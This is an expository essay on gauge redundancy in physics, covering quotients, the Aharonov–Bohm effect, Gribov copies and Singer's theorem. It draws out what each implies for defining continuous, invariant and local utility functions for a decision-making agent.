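Suppose a bank balance x is in a currency whose unit is arbitrary, so that multiplying x by any positive number is redundant. The three orbits are the positive balances, zero and the negative balances, which correspond to the different situations of being in credit, having nothing and being in debt. But a continuous invariant utility U must assign all three the same value. By invariance, U(x) = U(λx) for every positive λ, and λx approaches 0 as λ shrinks towards zero, so by continuity U(x) = U(0).

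An agent can do better with a discontinuous utility that is 1 in credit, 0 at zero and −1 in debt. This utility is invariant and has a well-defined expected value, the probability of credit minus the probability of debt. However, near zero an arbitrarily small error in measuring x can change the utility by 1 or 2.

Giving up continuity does not always help. Let a state consist of two angles, each measured as a fraction of a full turn, so that the states form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Suppose that advancing the first angle by t and the second by √2·t is redundant for any t. Because √2 is irrational, each orbit winds around the torus without ever closing up and passes arbitrarily close to every point. A continuous invariant utility is constant on each orbit, so it is constant everywhere.

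The torus has infinitely many orbits, so a utility function can assign 1 to one of them and 0 to all the others. But a single orbit has no area, so an agent whose uncertainty is spread smoothly over the torus gives it probability zero. More generally, a standard theorem about this flow implies that any invariant utility function with a well-defined average is constant except on a set of zero area. The agent would therefore assign the same expected utility to all its options, even if its utility function distinguished between individual orbits.

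If we treat the quotient only as a set, it always has invariant utilities, because we can assign any number to each orbit. But an agent also needs continuity to tolerate small errors and averages to weigh risks, and either requirement can make it indifferent between situations that the theory counts as distinct. Mathematicians also have quotients that record the maps between descriptions and so keep more information.

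### Does the quotient remove structure?

Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, argue that there are two different things we might remove by merging equivalent states, surplus structure and "representational redundancy". Their example of surplus structure comes from the philosopher James Ladyman. If we model a colourless gas as a collection of billiard balls and then paint the balls, models with different colours are not isomorphic, even though they represent the same gas. Representational redundancy is the freedom to use a single mathematical object to represent the same situation in many ways.

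Their example of this freedom uses a flat space of arrows, with no lengths or angles, to represent compass directions. Any arrow can stand for north, and any arrow that does not lie along the same line can stand for east. If we add lengths and angles, north must have length 1 and only two arrows can be east. If we also mark one arrow as north and another as east, we have no choices left. Each addition of structure removes some freedom, so one kind of surplus shrinks as the other grows.

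In *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, the same two philosophers apply this to the Marsden–Weinstein quotient. Moving states along their gauge orbits preserves all the structure of the constraint surface, including the energy. States on the same orbit are therefore already equivalent in the theory, which has no surplus structure for the quotient to remove. The quotient instead removes our freedom to represent one physical state by any point on an orbit. By the standard of the compass example, taking the quotient can even add structure, because the result lacks the symmetries that moved states along their orbits.

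The claim that the quotient adds structure depends on a particular way of comparing theories, as Bradley and Weatherall acknowledge, and it does not mean that the quotient supports more utilities. But the distinction matters for repairing a utility. If an agent prefers red balls, its preference is about something in its model, and its designer can delete the colours. An agent with the utility U = x1 on the constraint surface relies on an origin that the surface's own structure does not provide, so its designer has nothing similar to delete.

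The symmetries of the constraint surface are also a poor guide to which states a designer should merge. In the two-particle example, we can move only the second particle, from (3, 7) to (3, 8), without changing the momenta. This preserves the energy ½p2² and the form ω on the surface, but it changes the separation. If we merged all states that such symmetries connect, a utility such as −(x2 − x1)² would have no single value on a merged state. Only motion along the gauge orbits is arbitrary in Dirac's sense, and the designer also needs this fact to know which states to merge.

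Supporters of the quotient can reply that a well-posed initial value problem, in which the present state determines a unique future, requires it. A state on the constraint surface has many futures because v is arbitrary, but in the quotient it has only one. Bradley and Weatherall accept this as a practical reason to use the quotient. An agent has the same reason, since it must predict the results of its actions.

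However, the reply supports invariant utilities more strongly than quotienting. If the separation d is now 4 and p2 = 1, it will be 6 after two units of time for any choice of v. An agent that cares only about d can compute this on the constraint surface without merging any states. Every utility defined on the quotient has a predictable value, whereas on the constraint surface the designer has to check each utility.

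### What gauge variables record about other systems

Rovelli has a different objection to quotienting, which is that quotienting each system separately discards variables needed to describe the systems together. In *Why Gauge?*, he imagines a world that contains only a fleet of N spaceships, which can measure their distances from one another but have no fixed point to measure from. The N − 1 gaps between neighbouring ships describe the fleet completely. Then a fleet of M alien ships arrives, with M − 1 gaps of its own. The two lists contain N + M − 2 numbers, but the combined fleet has N + M − 1 gaps. The missing number is the gap between the fleets, c = y1 − xN, which depends on the positions of the first alien ship (y1) and the last original ship (xN), both of which were redundant when each fleet was alone.

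If a designer had quotiented the model of each fleet separately, the agent could not have a preference about whether the fleets meet without an additional variable. A designer who had kept the positions could write U = −c² directly. This utility does not change when both fleets shift by the same amount, and after the fleets meet, only such common shifts are redundant. So the designer should combine the systems first and quotient afterwards.

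The bank balance shows how much difference the order can make. If we add the positive price p of a loaf of bread in the same currency, a change of unit multiplies x and p by the same number. Alone, the balance has three orbits and the price has one, so quotienting them separately leaves three possible states for the pair. Quotienting them together leaves a state for every value of x/p, the number of loaves the agent can afford. Since x/p is continuous and invariant, the agent no longer has to be indifferent between credit and debt.

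Rovelli argues that physics works the same way. We can describe an isolated electromagnetic field by gauge-invariant quantities, but the standard equations couple it to charged matter through its potential, which is not invariant. *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) concludes more generally that if we write a coupling between two relational systems using only variables that belong to one or the other, some of those variables must be gauge-variant, although their combination is invariant. Rovelli calls such variables "handles" through which systems couple.

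We can also measure gauge-dependent quantities, in a sense. A gravitational-wave detector measures components of the gravitational field that are not invariant by themselves, but the reading is an invariant fact about the field and the detector together. The equations for the field alone cannot predict the reading, because it also depends on the detector. Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, adds the example of a black hole. In the equations for a lone, non-rotating black hole, its position and velocity are pure gauge, yet astronomers can locate a real black hole relative to its galaxy.

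This is a good reason to keep x1 in a model that may later have to include something else, but a weaker reason to value x1. When the aliens arrive, U = x1 could become the first ship's position relative to the nearest alien ship, the farthest one or the middle of their fleet, and these definitions can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. If the model already covers the whole universe, no second fleet can arrive, and the agent can measure x1 only against things already in the model.

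## The Aharonov–Bohm effect and invariant facts that belong to no place, 1959 to today

When a designer quotients the models of Rovelli's two fleets separately, the gap between the fleets disappears. Electromagnetism has a similar case in which the two parts are regions of empty space. Electrons that pass on both sides of a shielded magnet respond to its field without entering it, even though the field on either side is the same as if the magnet were absent. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted this effect in 1959.

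### The potential and the field

Physicists can describe a steady magnetic field B by a vector potential A, which assigns an arrow to each point of space. B is the curl of A, which measures how strongly A circulates around each point. We can add to A the gradient ∇λ of any smooth function λ, which is λ's rate of change in each direction. A gradient has no curl, so replacing A by A + ∇λ leaves B unchanged. This gauge freedom is much larger than the freedom to shift two particles along a line, because λ can take a different value at every point. If the fields vary with time, the electric potential V must also change, to V − ∂λ/∂t. The electric field E and the magnetic field B are invariant, and together they make up the field strength F.

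Berghofer and colleagues trace this freedom to an 1856 paper by James Clerk Maxwell. Heinrich Hertz and Oliver Heaviside later eliminated the potentials from Maxwell's equations. This works in classical physics because the force on a charged particle depends only on E and B. But force is not fundamental in quantum mechanics, and the theory's basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, contains the potentials.

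That equation describes a particle of charge q by a wave function ψ, which assigns each point a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The squared magnitude gives the probability of finding the particle there. A gauge transformation now changes two things together:

A → A + ∇λ and ψ → e^(iqλ/ħ) ψ,

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. The second change turns the phase of ψ but leaves every probability alone.

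A geometric description puts a dial at each point of space, with the phase of ψ as its hand. Mathematicians call the collection of dials a bundle. The dials have no common zero. A connection is a rule for carrying a hand from one dial to the next without turning it, and A expresses that rule relative to a zero marked on each dial. A gauge transformation moves the marks. A hand carried around a closed loop can come back turned, and the angle of that turn is the loop's holonomy. The holonomy does not depend on the marks, because the hand ends on the dial where it began. F is the curvature of the connection, which gives the holonomy of very small loops.

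### The phase around a solenoid

A current through a solenoid, a long coil of wire, produces a magnetic field B inside the coil and almost none outside. In Aharonov and Bohm's experiment, a beam of electrons splits in two, passes on both sides of the solenoid and recombines to form an interference pattern. Shielding keeps the electrons out of the coil, so B is zero along both paths.

Berghofer and colleagues derive the effect by using a different gauge function on each path. With the current off, the wave at the screen is ψ1 + ψ2, with one part from each path. With the current on, B is still zero along the first path, so some function λ1 has a gradient equal to A there. The first part of the wave therefore becomes e^(iqλ1/ħ) ψ1. The same reasoning gives a function λ2 for the second path, and the pattern on the screen is

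|ψ1 + e^(iq(λ2 − λ1)/ħ) ψ2|².

If both functions are zero where the beam splits, each equals the integral of A along its own path. Their difference is the integral of A around the closed loop, which by Stokes' theorem equals the magnetic flux Φ through the loop. The phase difference is therefore

Δ = (q/ħ) ∮ A·dx = qΦ/ħ.

Adding ∇λ to A does not affect Δ, because λ returns to its starting value at the end of the loop.

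An electron's charge has magnitude e, so a flux of h/2e gives Δ = π and a phase factor e^(iΔ) of −1. Two equal waves that reinforced each other now cancel, and a bright fringe becomes dark. A flux of h/e, called a flux quantum, gives Δ = 2π and restores the original pattern. We can choose a gauge in which A vanishes along the left path or along the right path, but not along both unless the flux is zero.

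### The experiments

Robert Chambers observed the shift in 1960, using a thin magnetised iron whisker in place of the solenoid. But a magnet with two ends always leaks some field, so a sceptic could attribute the shift to the leak. *A Geometric Journey Through the Aharonov–Bohm Effect* (Powell, 2026) mentions another experimental objection, that electrons might penetrate the magnet.

Akira Tonomura and colleagues dealt with both objections in 1986. They made ring-shaped magnets about 5 micrometres across, in which the field runs around the ring and has no ends to leak from. They covered each magnet completely with niobium and then copper, which kept the electrons out. Below 9.2 kelvin, niobium is a superconductor and confines the field further. Powell reports that just above that temperature, the leakage was less than a twentieth of a flux quantum. Once the niobium was superconducting, the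 experimenters estimated that the leakage was far below a two-hundredth of a flux quantum.

Tonomura's team sent an electron wave through the hole in the ring and around the outside, then combined it with a reference wave to measure the relative phase. A superconducting shield restricts the flux it encloses to whole multiples of h/2e. A flux of N·h/2e gives a phase factor of (−1)^N, so the two parts of the wave should differ in phase by either zero or half a cycle. The team found a difference of zero in some rings and half a cycle in others.

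Overstreet and colleagues detected a gravitational analogue in 2022. According to *Massive quantum systems as interfaces of quantum mechanics and gravity* (2023), they used laser pulses to send rubidium atoms along two paths near a mass of about a kilogram. *Looking for the quantum aspects of gravity in the gravitational Aharonov-Bohm experiment* (2024) compares this to the electric version of the effect, in which the two paths have different electric potentials. Here the mass gives them different gravitational potentials, and it has to be placed so that other contributions to the phase stay small. The difference in potential between the paths is invariant, since adding a constant to the potential everywhere would not change it.

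### What the electron responds to

Physicists agree on the size of the shift but not on its cause. One possibility is that the field inside the solenoid acts on the electrons from a distance. In the interview *Theoretical Discovery, Experiment, and Controversy in the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (2025), Aharonov recalls that in 1959 he and Bohm thought they had shown that potentials play a fundamental role, but he now regards the shift as a non-local effect of the field. Wallace (2014), in *Deflating the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*, finds action at a distance awkward because the Schrödinger equation appears to describe a local interaction between ψ and A.

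Treating A as real instead means accepting "one true gauge" that no experiment could identify, and a future for A that the equations do not determine. Philosophers who accept a preferred gauge disagree about which it is, and Gomes (2025), in *The Aharonov-Bohm effect*, lists defenders of three. Wakamatsu (2025), in *Unveiling the role of vector potential in the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, argues that A contains an essentially unique gauge-invariant part, and that this part alone explains the phase. But Wallace proves that any gauge-invariant description of A alone must sometimes fail to be local. For example, the Coulomb gauge picks out a single A only given a condition at infinity, so the invariant facts near a point do not determine A there.

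A third option is to treat the holonomies as the basic facts. Tai Tsun Wu and Chen Ning Yang argued in 1975 that F contains too little information and the phase along a path too much, while the phase factors around closed loops contain exactly enough. The philosopher Richard Healey defended a holonomy interpretation in 2007. Wallace gives a short proof that loop integrals capture everything invariant about A. If two potentials have the same integral around every loop, integrating their difference from a fixed point to x gives the same result along every path. This result defines a function λ(x), and the potentials differ by ∇λ.

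Wallace has three objections to making loops basic. First, the equations of motion have no natural formulation in terms of loops. Second, the value for a large loop must equal the sum of the values for the smaller loops that compose it, which is hard to explain unless both come from a field such as A. Third, a region can have facts that the facts about its parts don't determine. If we cover the space around the solenoid with two overlapping regions, neither of which surrounds it, every loop within either region has the value zero, but a loop that passes through both and surrounds the solenoid can have a nonzero value.

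Gomes and Wallace both compare this to a paper cone, made by cutting a wedge from a flat sheet and joining the edges. If we carry an arrow around the tip without ever turning it, it comes back rotated by the angle of the wedge. Yet the paper is flat everywhere except at the tip, and half of the cone's side unrolls into a flat sheet. Gomes concludes that the effect is local, because the connection acts at each point. Two arrows carried around opposite sides of the tip point in different directions when they meet, though neither has turned on the way. *On the Meaning of Local Symmetries* (François and Ravera, 2025) also treats the effect as carrying phases along paths. This removes the mystery about where the phase arises, but if neither arrow turns, the difference between them is not a sum of turns made along the way.

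### Attempts to give the phase a place

Wallace's own solution is to consider A and ψ together. Let θ be the phase of ψ. A gauge transformation adds (q/ħ)∇λ to both ∇θ and (q/ħ)A, so the difference

∇θ − (q/ħ)A

is invariant, and its value at a point depends only on the fields near that point. Wherever ψ is not zero, this quantity and the magnitude of ψ determine every invariant fact about the two fields, including the holonomies up to whole turns. The magnitude of ψ can be as small as 10^−1000. The facts about two overlapping regions can fail to determine the whole only if their overlap consists of separate pieces and ψ is exactly zero throughout at least one of them. In the quantum mechanics of a single particle, that can last for no more than an instant. The price is that A and ψ no longer represent two separate things, because only their combination has this local description.

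Others have looked to the solenoid for a local explanation. Vaidman (2011), in *On the role of potentials in the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, argued that the source of the potential gradually acquires the phase through the electron's field, so potentials are unnecessary. Aharonov, Cohen and Rohrlich (2015), in *Nonlocality of the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*, replied that the effect also has an instantaneous aspect, which local invariant quantities cannot explain.

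Marletto and Vedral (2019), in *The Aharonov-Bohm phase is locally generated (like all other quantum phases)*, pointed out that Vaidman's account does not explain how an experimenter can detect the phase on the electron if it arises at the solenoid. They treated the electromagnetic field as quantum too, and concluded that the phase builds up gradually along the path through entanglement between the electron and the field's photons. They proposed to measure part of the phase before the paths meet, by comparing the electron with a reference electron on each side. *Local description of the Aharonov-Bohm effect with a quantum electromagnetic field* (2019) likewise predicts measurable phases for paths that do not enclose the solenoid.

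Critics doubt that such a measurement would avoid a closed loop. *Probing quantum coherence at a distance and Aharonov-Bohm non-locality* (2020) points out that the reference particle can also acquire a phase, and that only the total phase around a closed loop in spacetime is gauge-independent. Gao (2026), in *Comment on "Aharonov-Bohm Phase is Locally Generated Like All Other Quantum Phases"*, finds that Marletto and Vedral's formula for the interaction energy has the wrong sign and is too small by a factor of 2. Gao adds that, even with these errors corrected, the formula matches the standard result only in the Coulomb gauge and for steady fields. Gao also repeats the basic objection to open paths, which is that adding ∇λ to A changes the phase between two points by an amount proportional to the difference in λ between them, and this difference can take any value.

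### A utility that depends on the phase

The effect also limits how an agent can value a situation by adding up the values of its parts, though these papers are not about utilities. Take a ring of empty space around a shielded solenoid, with no charged matter in it for now. Cut the ring into a left half and a right half that meet at two places, P and Q. Let a be the phase (q/ħ)∫A·dx from P to Q through the left half, and let b be the same quantity through the right half. The phase around the whole ring is a − b.

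A gauge transformation adds the same number to a and b, because both paths start at P and end at Q. It leaves their difference, which determines the phase, unchanged, just as shifting two particles equally along a line preserves their separation. An invariant utility for the left half must be the same for a and a + c for every c, so it cannot depend on a. The field there is zero, so the left half has the same value with or without flux in the solenoid. The same is true of the right half.

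Suppose that an agent's utility is 1 if the phase factor around the ring is −1, and 0 if it is +1. Increasing the flux from zero to half a flux quantum raises this utility from 0 to 1 but does not change any invariant utility of either half. The utility therefore cannot be a sum, a product or any other function of invariant utilities of the halves.

This is a more serious failure than the usual kind, such as when an agent wants two towns to have equal incomes. That agent cannot value each town separately and add the values, but it can calculate its utility from the two incomes. In the ring, even a complete invariant description of each half is not enough to calculate the utility. The agent also needs to know how the halves fit together, which a mathematician can record as maps between their descriptions at P and Q.

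Gauge fixing can divide an agent's utility between the two halves, but the division depends on the gauge. If the utility is a − b, then in any gauge the left half contributes a and the right half contributes −b. One gauge sets a to zero and puts all the value in the right half, while another sets b to zero and puts it all in the left. The agent therefore could not use these contributions to decide which half matters more.

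If Wallace is right, charged matter lets the agent calculate its utility from the invariant states of the ring's two halves, provided ψ is nonzero throughout the ring. Integrating ∇θ − (q/ħ)A from P to Q along each half gives that half an invariant phase, and the difference between the two phases is the phase around the ring, up to whole turns. The agent still cannot calculate its utility by adding separate values for the halves, as four possible cases show.

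| Phase of the left half | Phase of the right half | Phase factor around the ring | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | half a turn | −1 | 1 |
| half a turn | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| half a turn | half a turn | +1 | 0 |

If the utility were a sum, the first and last rows would have the same total as the middle two, because each pair contains both states of the left half and both states of the right. But the actual totals are 0 and 2. The problem is now like the one with the two towns.

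Wallace also notes that, in quantum field theory, the flux should slightly alter the lowest-energy state of the quantum field outside the solenoid, even when no particles are present. To Wallace's knowledge, nobody had measured this effect. While the field stays in that state, each half of the space would contain its own record of the phase factor, and the agent could assign half of its utility to each.

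### Which values are affected

The failure in the empty ring concerns utilities that depend on the ring's state at one time. A utility over histories can also use the electric field that exists outside the solenoid while its current is rising. By Faraday's law, the integral of E around the ring and over time equals minus the change in flux. Each half of the ring makes its own invariant contribution to this total, so an agent that knows the flux was zero at the start can recover the phase from the histories of the two halves.

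The problem does not arise for most ordinary values. The energy of an electromagnetic field depends on the squares of E and B at each point, so the energies of separate regions add up to the total. The number of people who live in comfort adds up in the same way, provided that each person has a location. Even an agent that wants electrons to land on a particular part of the screen has a local utility, because the landings happen there. It has reason to control the phase, but only as a means of affecting where the electrons land.

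An agent that does value the phase itself can avoid the problem by including the inside of the solenoid in its model. The flux is the total of B over the coil's cross-section, so the agent can add up the flux through small patches and calculate the phase from the sum. If its utility is proportional to the flux, the utility is also a sum of local values. If the agent leaves out the solenoid, separate invariant descriptions of the empty halves cannot replace it.

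Including every point is not always enough if the agent's utility depends only on F. The weak and strong nuclear forces have potentials whose gauge transformations do not commute, so their order matters. Gomes gives an example of two such potentials on a plane with no hole. They have the same field strength everywhere, but no gauge transformation connects them. A utility that depended only on F would give them the same value, even though they represent different situations.

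## Gauge fixing and the theorem that limits it, 1967 to today

For the weak and strong forces, the field strength F can miss differences between situations, so physicists usually keep the potential A and fix a gauge. For two particles on a line, many rules choose exactly one description of each situation, but a 1978 theorem shows that no continuous rule can do so for the weak and strong forces under standard conditions. A utility function that relies on a gauge may therefore assign very different values to nearly identical situations.

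### Counting each situation once

Physicists call the theories of the weak and strong forces non-Abelian because their gauge transformations do not commute. To make predictions, they average over every potential A, weighting each by e^(−S), where S is an invariant number called the action. All the potentials in an orbit have the same weight, and each orbit is infinitely large, so the total is infinite. Rao (2024), in *Gribov Problem and Stochastic Quantization*, explains why a remedy from electromagnetism fails here. In electromagnetism, physicists can add a term that controls the divergence of A. This is harmless because the divergence then doesn't interact with anything else. Non-Abelian potentials interact with themselves, so the same term would change the physics.

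Ludvig Faddeev and Victor Popov published a method that works for both kinds of theory in 1967. They chose a gauge condition F(A) = 0 (here F is a function that defines the gauge, not the field strength) and inserted the number 1 into the average in the form

1 = Δ(A) · ∫ δ(F(g·A)) dg.

The integral runs over all gauge transformations g. The delta function δ is zero except where g·A satisfies the gauge condition, and the determinant Δ(A) corrects for how steeply F changes there. A change of variables then turns the integral over g into a constant factor that cancels out of every average, leaving an average over only the potentials that satisfy the condition.

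Pereira's *The Gribov problem on the horizon* (2026) compares the formula to the integral of δ(f(x)) for an ordinary function f. That integral equals the sum of 1/|f′(x)| over the zeros of f. It reduces to 1/f′(x) only if f has a single zero and a positive slope there. Faddeev and Popov's method likewise assumes that each orbit meets the gauge condition exactly once and that the determinant is positive.

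A toy model from Lechtenfeld (2013), *On the Gribov problem in Yang-Mills theory*, helps to show what happens when a gauge condition crosses some orbits more than once. The orbits are circles, as in the earlier example of a plane with redundant rotations. Suppose the gauge condition is a curve that starts at the origin and doubles back on its way out, so that it crosses the circle of radius 1 once and the circle of radius 2 three times. If the two circles are equally likely and an agent's utility is the radius, its expected utility is 1.5. Counting every crossing gives the outer circle three times the weight and raises the expected utility to 1.75. The utility is invariant, but the faulty gauge distorts the probabilities. Giving crossings in opposite directions opposite signs would correct this example, since 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Lechtenfeld mentions the hope that most of the extra crossings cancel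 this way in the real theory.

### Gribov copies

In 1978 Vladimir Gribov showed that a gauge orbit in a non-Abelian theory can contain more than one field that satisfies the Coulomb condition, ∇·A = 0. This cannot happen in electromagnetism. If A and A + ∇λ both satisfy the condition, then ∇²λ = 0, and the only solution that vanishes at infinity is λ = 0.

In a non-Abelian theory, a small gauge transformation α changes A by −Dα, where the derivative D itself depends on A. If A satisfies the Coulomb condition, the transformed potential also satisfies it when

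−∇·(Dα) = 0.

When A is close to zero, the operator −∇·D is close to −∇², whose eigenvalues are all positive except for the zero eigenvalue of constant functions, so the equation has only constant solutions. As A grows, so does the part of the operator that depends on A. Lechtenfeld notes that this part has zero trace, so it has negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones. For a large enough A, the lowest positive eigenvalue of the whole operator must therefore fall to zero. The equation then has a nonconstant solution, and A has a close neighbour on its orbit that satisfies the same condition. Physicists call such extra representatives Gribov copies.

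Copies can also be far apart. Singer reports in *Some Remarks on the Gribov Ambiguity* Gribov's finding that the orbit of the zero potential, which describes empty space, meets the Coulomb condition again far from zero.

Pereira notes that copies do not undermine the usual calculations at high energies, where A = 0 is a good starting point. They may matter at low energies, where physicists want to explain why quarks and gluons never appear alone.

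### A square root with no continuous choice

Gribov's result leaves open whether another condition would work better. A much simpler example shows how every continuous rule can fail. Suppose each description is a point z on the unit circle in the complex plane, and z and −z describe the same situation. We can identify the situation by w = z², which also lies on the unit circle. A gauge is a rule that chooses one of the two square roots of each w.

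Suppose we start at w = 1 with the root z = 1 and follow the root continuously. When w has gone once around the circle, z has gone only halfway and is at −1. So any rule that always chooses the same root for the same w has to jump somewhere. A continuous rule would also divide the circle of z into two separate loops, the chosen roots and the rejected ones, which is impossible because the circle is connected.

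Now let U be the imaginary part of z, and let the gauge choose the principal root, which has a positive real part. If w is at an angle φ between −180° and 180°, the principal root is at φ/2 and the utility is sin(φ/2). The utility approaches 1 as w approaches −1 from above, and −1 as w approaches −1 from below. The situations at 179° and −179° are almost the same, but one is nearly the best possible and the other nearly the worst. An agent that can measure w only to within a few degrees could not tell which one it was in.

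The utility can be continuous even where the root jumps. If the gauge instead chooses the root with a positive imaginary part, the root jumps between −1 and 1 at w = 1, but U is zero at both, so the utility is continuous. For any continuous U, we can find a similar place to put the jump, because U(z) − U(−z) changes sign as z moves halfway around the circle and so must be zero somewhere. But the designer then has to choose the gauge to suit the utility, and the same gauge may not suit another utility. If one agent values the imaginary part of z and another values the real part, no single jump leaves both utilities continuous, because the two parts are never both zero.

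The two gauges also give different utilities in situations far from any jump. At w = −i, the utility is about −0.71 with the principal root and 0.71 with the other one.

### Singer's theorem

Singer proved that the same kind of obstruction affects non-Abelian gauge theories. His theorem states that, for a fixed bundle over the four-dimensional sphere, no continuous map chooses exactly one connection from each orbit. The sphere is four-dimensional space with a single point added at infinity, and it represents a theory in which gauge transformations approach the identity far away. Singer assumes that the gauge group is SU(N) with N at least 2, but notes that the results hold for any compact, connected, semisimple group. The theorem also holds on the three-dimensional sphere, which represents space at a single time, so replacing Coulomb's formula with a better one cannot remove the problem.

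The proof compares the homotopy groups of different spaces, which describe their holes. All the homotopy groups of a space are trivial if every sphere in it, of any dimension, can shrink to a point without leaving the space. This is true of the space of all connections because a straight line within it joins any two of them. Singer then excludes the connections with extra symmetry and shows that the homotopy groups of the remaining space are also trivial.

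If a continuous choice existed, we could specify each remaining connection by its orbit and the gauge transformation that reaches it from the orbit's chosen connection. The space of these connections would then be a product of the space of orbits and the group of gauge transformations. A product has trivial homotopy groups only if both factors do, so the group of gauge transformations would need trivial homotopy groups too, but Singer shows that some of its homotopy groups are nontrivial.

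For N greater than 2 on the four-dimensional sphere, a loop of gauge transformations shows why. Multiplying by an Nth root of 1 at every point leaves every connection unchanged, so Singer treats this transformation as equivalent to the identity. The gauge transformations form a connected set, so some path leads from the identity to this multiplication. Since the two ends are treated as the same, the path is a closed loop, and it cannot be shrunk to a point.

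A continuous choice of square root is impossible for a similar reason. It would make the circle of z a product of the circle of w and a two-element group, which is two separate circles rather than one. A corresponding theorem in machine learning limits learned functions that depend on a chosen representative of each input.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to electromagnetism, whose gauge group is Abelian. It also depends on conditions at infinity. For example, an axial gauge sets one component of A to zero everywhere. We can reach it by solving a separate equation along each line in that component's direction, but the resulting transformation need not approach the identity far away. Singer remarks that such algebraic gauges are easy to find if we impose no conditions at infinity.

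A discontinuous gauge can also avoid copies, though for utilities the discontinuity is a drawback. Lechtenfeld gives planar and hyperaxial gauges as examples, but considers them very cumbersome and perhaps too laborious for calculations.

Singer suggested using different gauges in different places. His method covers the space of orbits with overlapping patches, fixes a gauge in each, and combines the results with weights that add up to 1 and fade to zero at the edge of each patch. The same procedure can produce a continuous invariant utility. In the square-root example, we could use the principal root near w = 1 and gradually replace its utility with that of the other root as w approaches −1. The designer then has to choose the patches and weights as well as the gauges. Singer added that the method would be useful in physics if someone could describe the patches explicitly.

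*Study of Gribov Copies in the Yang-Mills ensemble* (Fiorentini, Junior and colleagues, 2020) examines a version in which the patches do not overlap. It divides the potentials into sectors according to defects called center vortices and gives each sector its own gauge condition. It reports no copies of typical potentials in the sector without vortices, or of a simple potential with one vortex. A utility built this way could still jump at the border between two sectors.

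### Choosing the smallest potential

The most natural way to choose among copies is to take, on each orbit, the potential A with the smallest integral of A² over space. Wherever this integral is stationary along an orbit, A satisfies the Coulomb condition or, in four dimensions, the Landau condition. An orbit can satisfy the condition more than once because the integral can have many minima, maxima and saddle points.

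The Gribov region contains the local minima of the size along each orbit, where the operator −∇·D is positive. Dell'Antonio and Zwanziger (1991), in *Every Gauge Orbit Passes Inside the Gribov Horizon*, proved that the size reaches an absolute minimum on every orbit. Every orbit therefore meets the Gribov region, and physicists can restrict their calculations to it without losing any situations. But some orbits have several local minima, so copies remain. The fundamental modular region contains only the absolute minima.

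Even this smaller region does not provide a continuous gauge. It is convex, so it has no holes, but the space of orbits does. Van Baal explains in *Gribov Ambiguities and the Fundamental Domain* that the holes reappear when we identify points on the region's boundary. At a typical boundary point, two potentials on the same orbit tie for smallest. When a situation changes gradually past the tie, its representative jumps from one part of the boundary to another.

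Van Baal gives an example with the gauge group SU(2) in a box whose opposite faces are joined. Three numbers, C1, C2 and C3, describe a family of constant potentials that all satisfy the Coulomb condition. Gauge transformations can add 2π to any one of these numbers. In the Gribov region, each number lies between −2π and 2π, so the region can contain several gauge copies of the same potential. In the modular region, each lies between −π and π, and opposite faces of this cube represent the same physical situations.

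Suppose an agent has the utility U = C1 in the modular region. (This ignores a further redundancy that reverses the signs of all three numbers.) If C1 rises slowly past π, the utility drops abruptly from π to −π. Van Baal notes that if the theory includes quarks, the transformations that add 2π are no longer allowed. The modular region then extends from −2π to 2π, and the utility drops at 2π instead.

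### Calculations with copies

In lattice simulations, which replace spacetime with a finite grid, physicists can compute invariant quantities without fixing a gauge. Maas explains in *On gauge fixing* (2010) that they often fix one anyway, partly to compare results with other methods. A computer can search an orbit for a minimum, but finding the absolute minimum is NP-hard, which means that no fast general algorithm is known. Many simulations therefore use a randomly chosen local minimum. Others use the smallest minimum found, or the copy that best matches a preset value of some other quantity. Maas warns that these choices can give different values for gauge-dependent quantities.

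*Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) distinguishes two effects of copies on lattice results. Noise comes from the spread of a quantity's values across the copies, and distortion comes from the rule for choosing among them. Repeating a simulation can reduce the noise, but it would not remove the distortion.

According to Pereira, theorists who work without a lattice have no practical way to restrict their calculations to the modular region, so they use the Gribov region. The original version of this restriction predicted that the gluon propagator, which measures correlations in A, would vanish at zero momentum, but simulations in four dimensions found a nonzero value. A refined version of the theory agrees better with the simulations because it includes condensates, which are nonzero averages of certain products of fields in empty space. Pereira lists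 as open questions what effect the remaining copies have and how the restriction affects gauge-invariant quantities.

In *A regulated zero-temperature construction of the Fundamental Modular Region* (2026), Terin proposes to approach the modular region gradually by giving each copy a weight e^(−βF), where F now stands for the copy's size. As β grows, the smallest copy dominates, and if several copies tie for the smallest, the method averages over them. Terin tested this numerically on a small SU(2) system.

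A similar weighting would connect group averaging to gauge fixing for utilities. In the square-root example, write z = x + iy and give each root the weight e^(βx), which favours the principal root. The weighted average of U = y is

V = y · tanh(βx).

Replacing z by −z reverses the signs of both factors, so V is invariant. When β = 0, V is the ordinary group average, which is zero everywhere. As β grows, V approaches the utility of the principal root, but it is continuous for every finite β. The table compares V with the two gauges.

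| Angle of w | U at the principal root | U at the root with positive imaginary part | V with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 170° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 179° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 181° | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| 190° | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.70 |
| 270° | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The weighting replaces the sudden drop near 180° with a steep slope, so a small error in w has a limited effect. It does not justify the agent's preference for 170° over 190°, which comes from the decision to favour roots with a positive real part. The gauge in the third column does not reverse the order of either pair of roots in the model, but it makes the agent indifferent between the two situations.

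Gauge fixing therefore still gives an invariant utility, but one that may jump between nearly identical situations.

### Gauges with a physical meaning

Wallace (2024), in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing*, argues that philosophers have been too suspicious of gauge fixing. Equivalent potentials have the same representative in the Coulomb gauge, so "the value that A has here in the Coulomb gauge" is an invariant property of the situation. On this view, the real disadvantage of most gauges is that they are not local. For suitable conditions at infinity, the Coulomb-gauge potential in electromagnetism is

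A(x) = (1/4π) ∫ (∇×B)(x′) / |x − x′| d³x′,

which depends on the magnetic field B at every distance from x. An agent that valued this potential in its own laboratory would therefore have preferences about magnetic fields in other galaxies.

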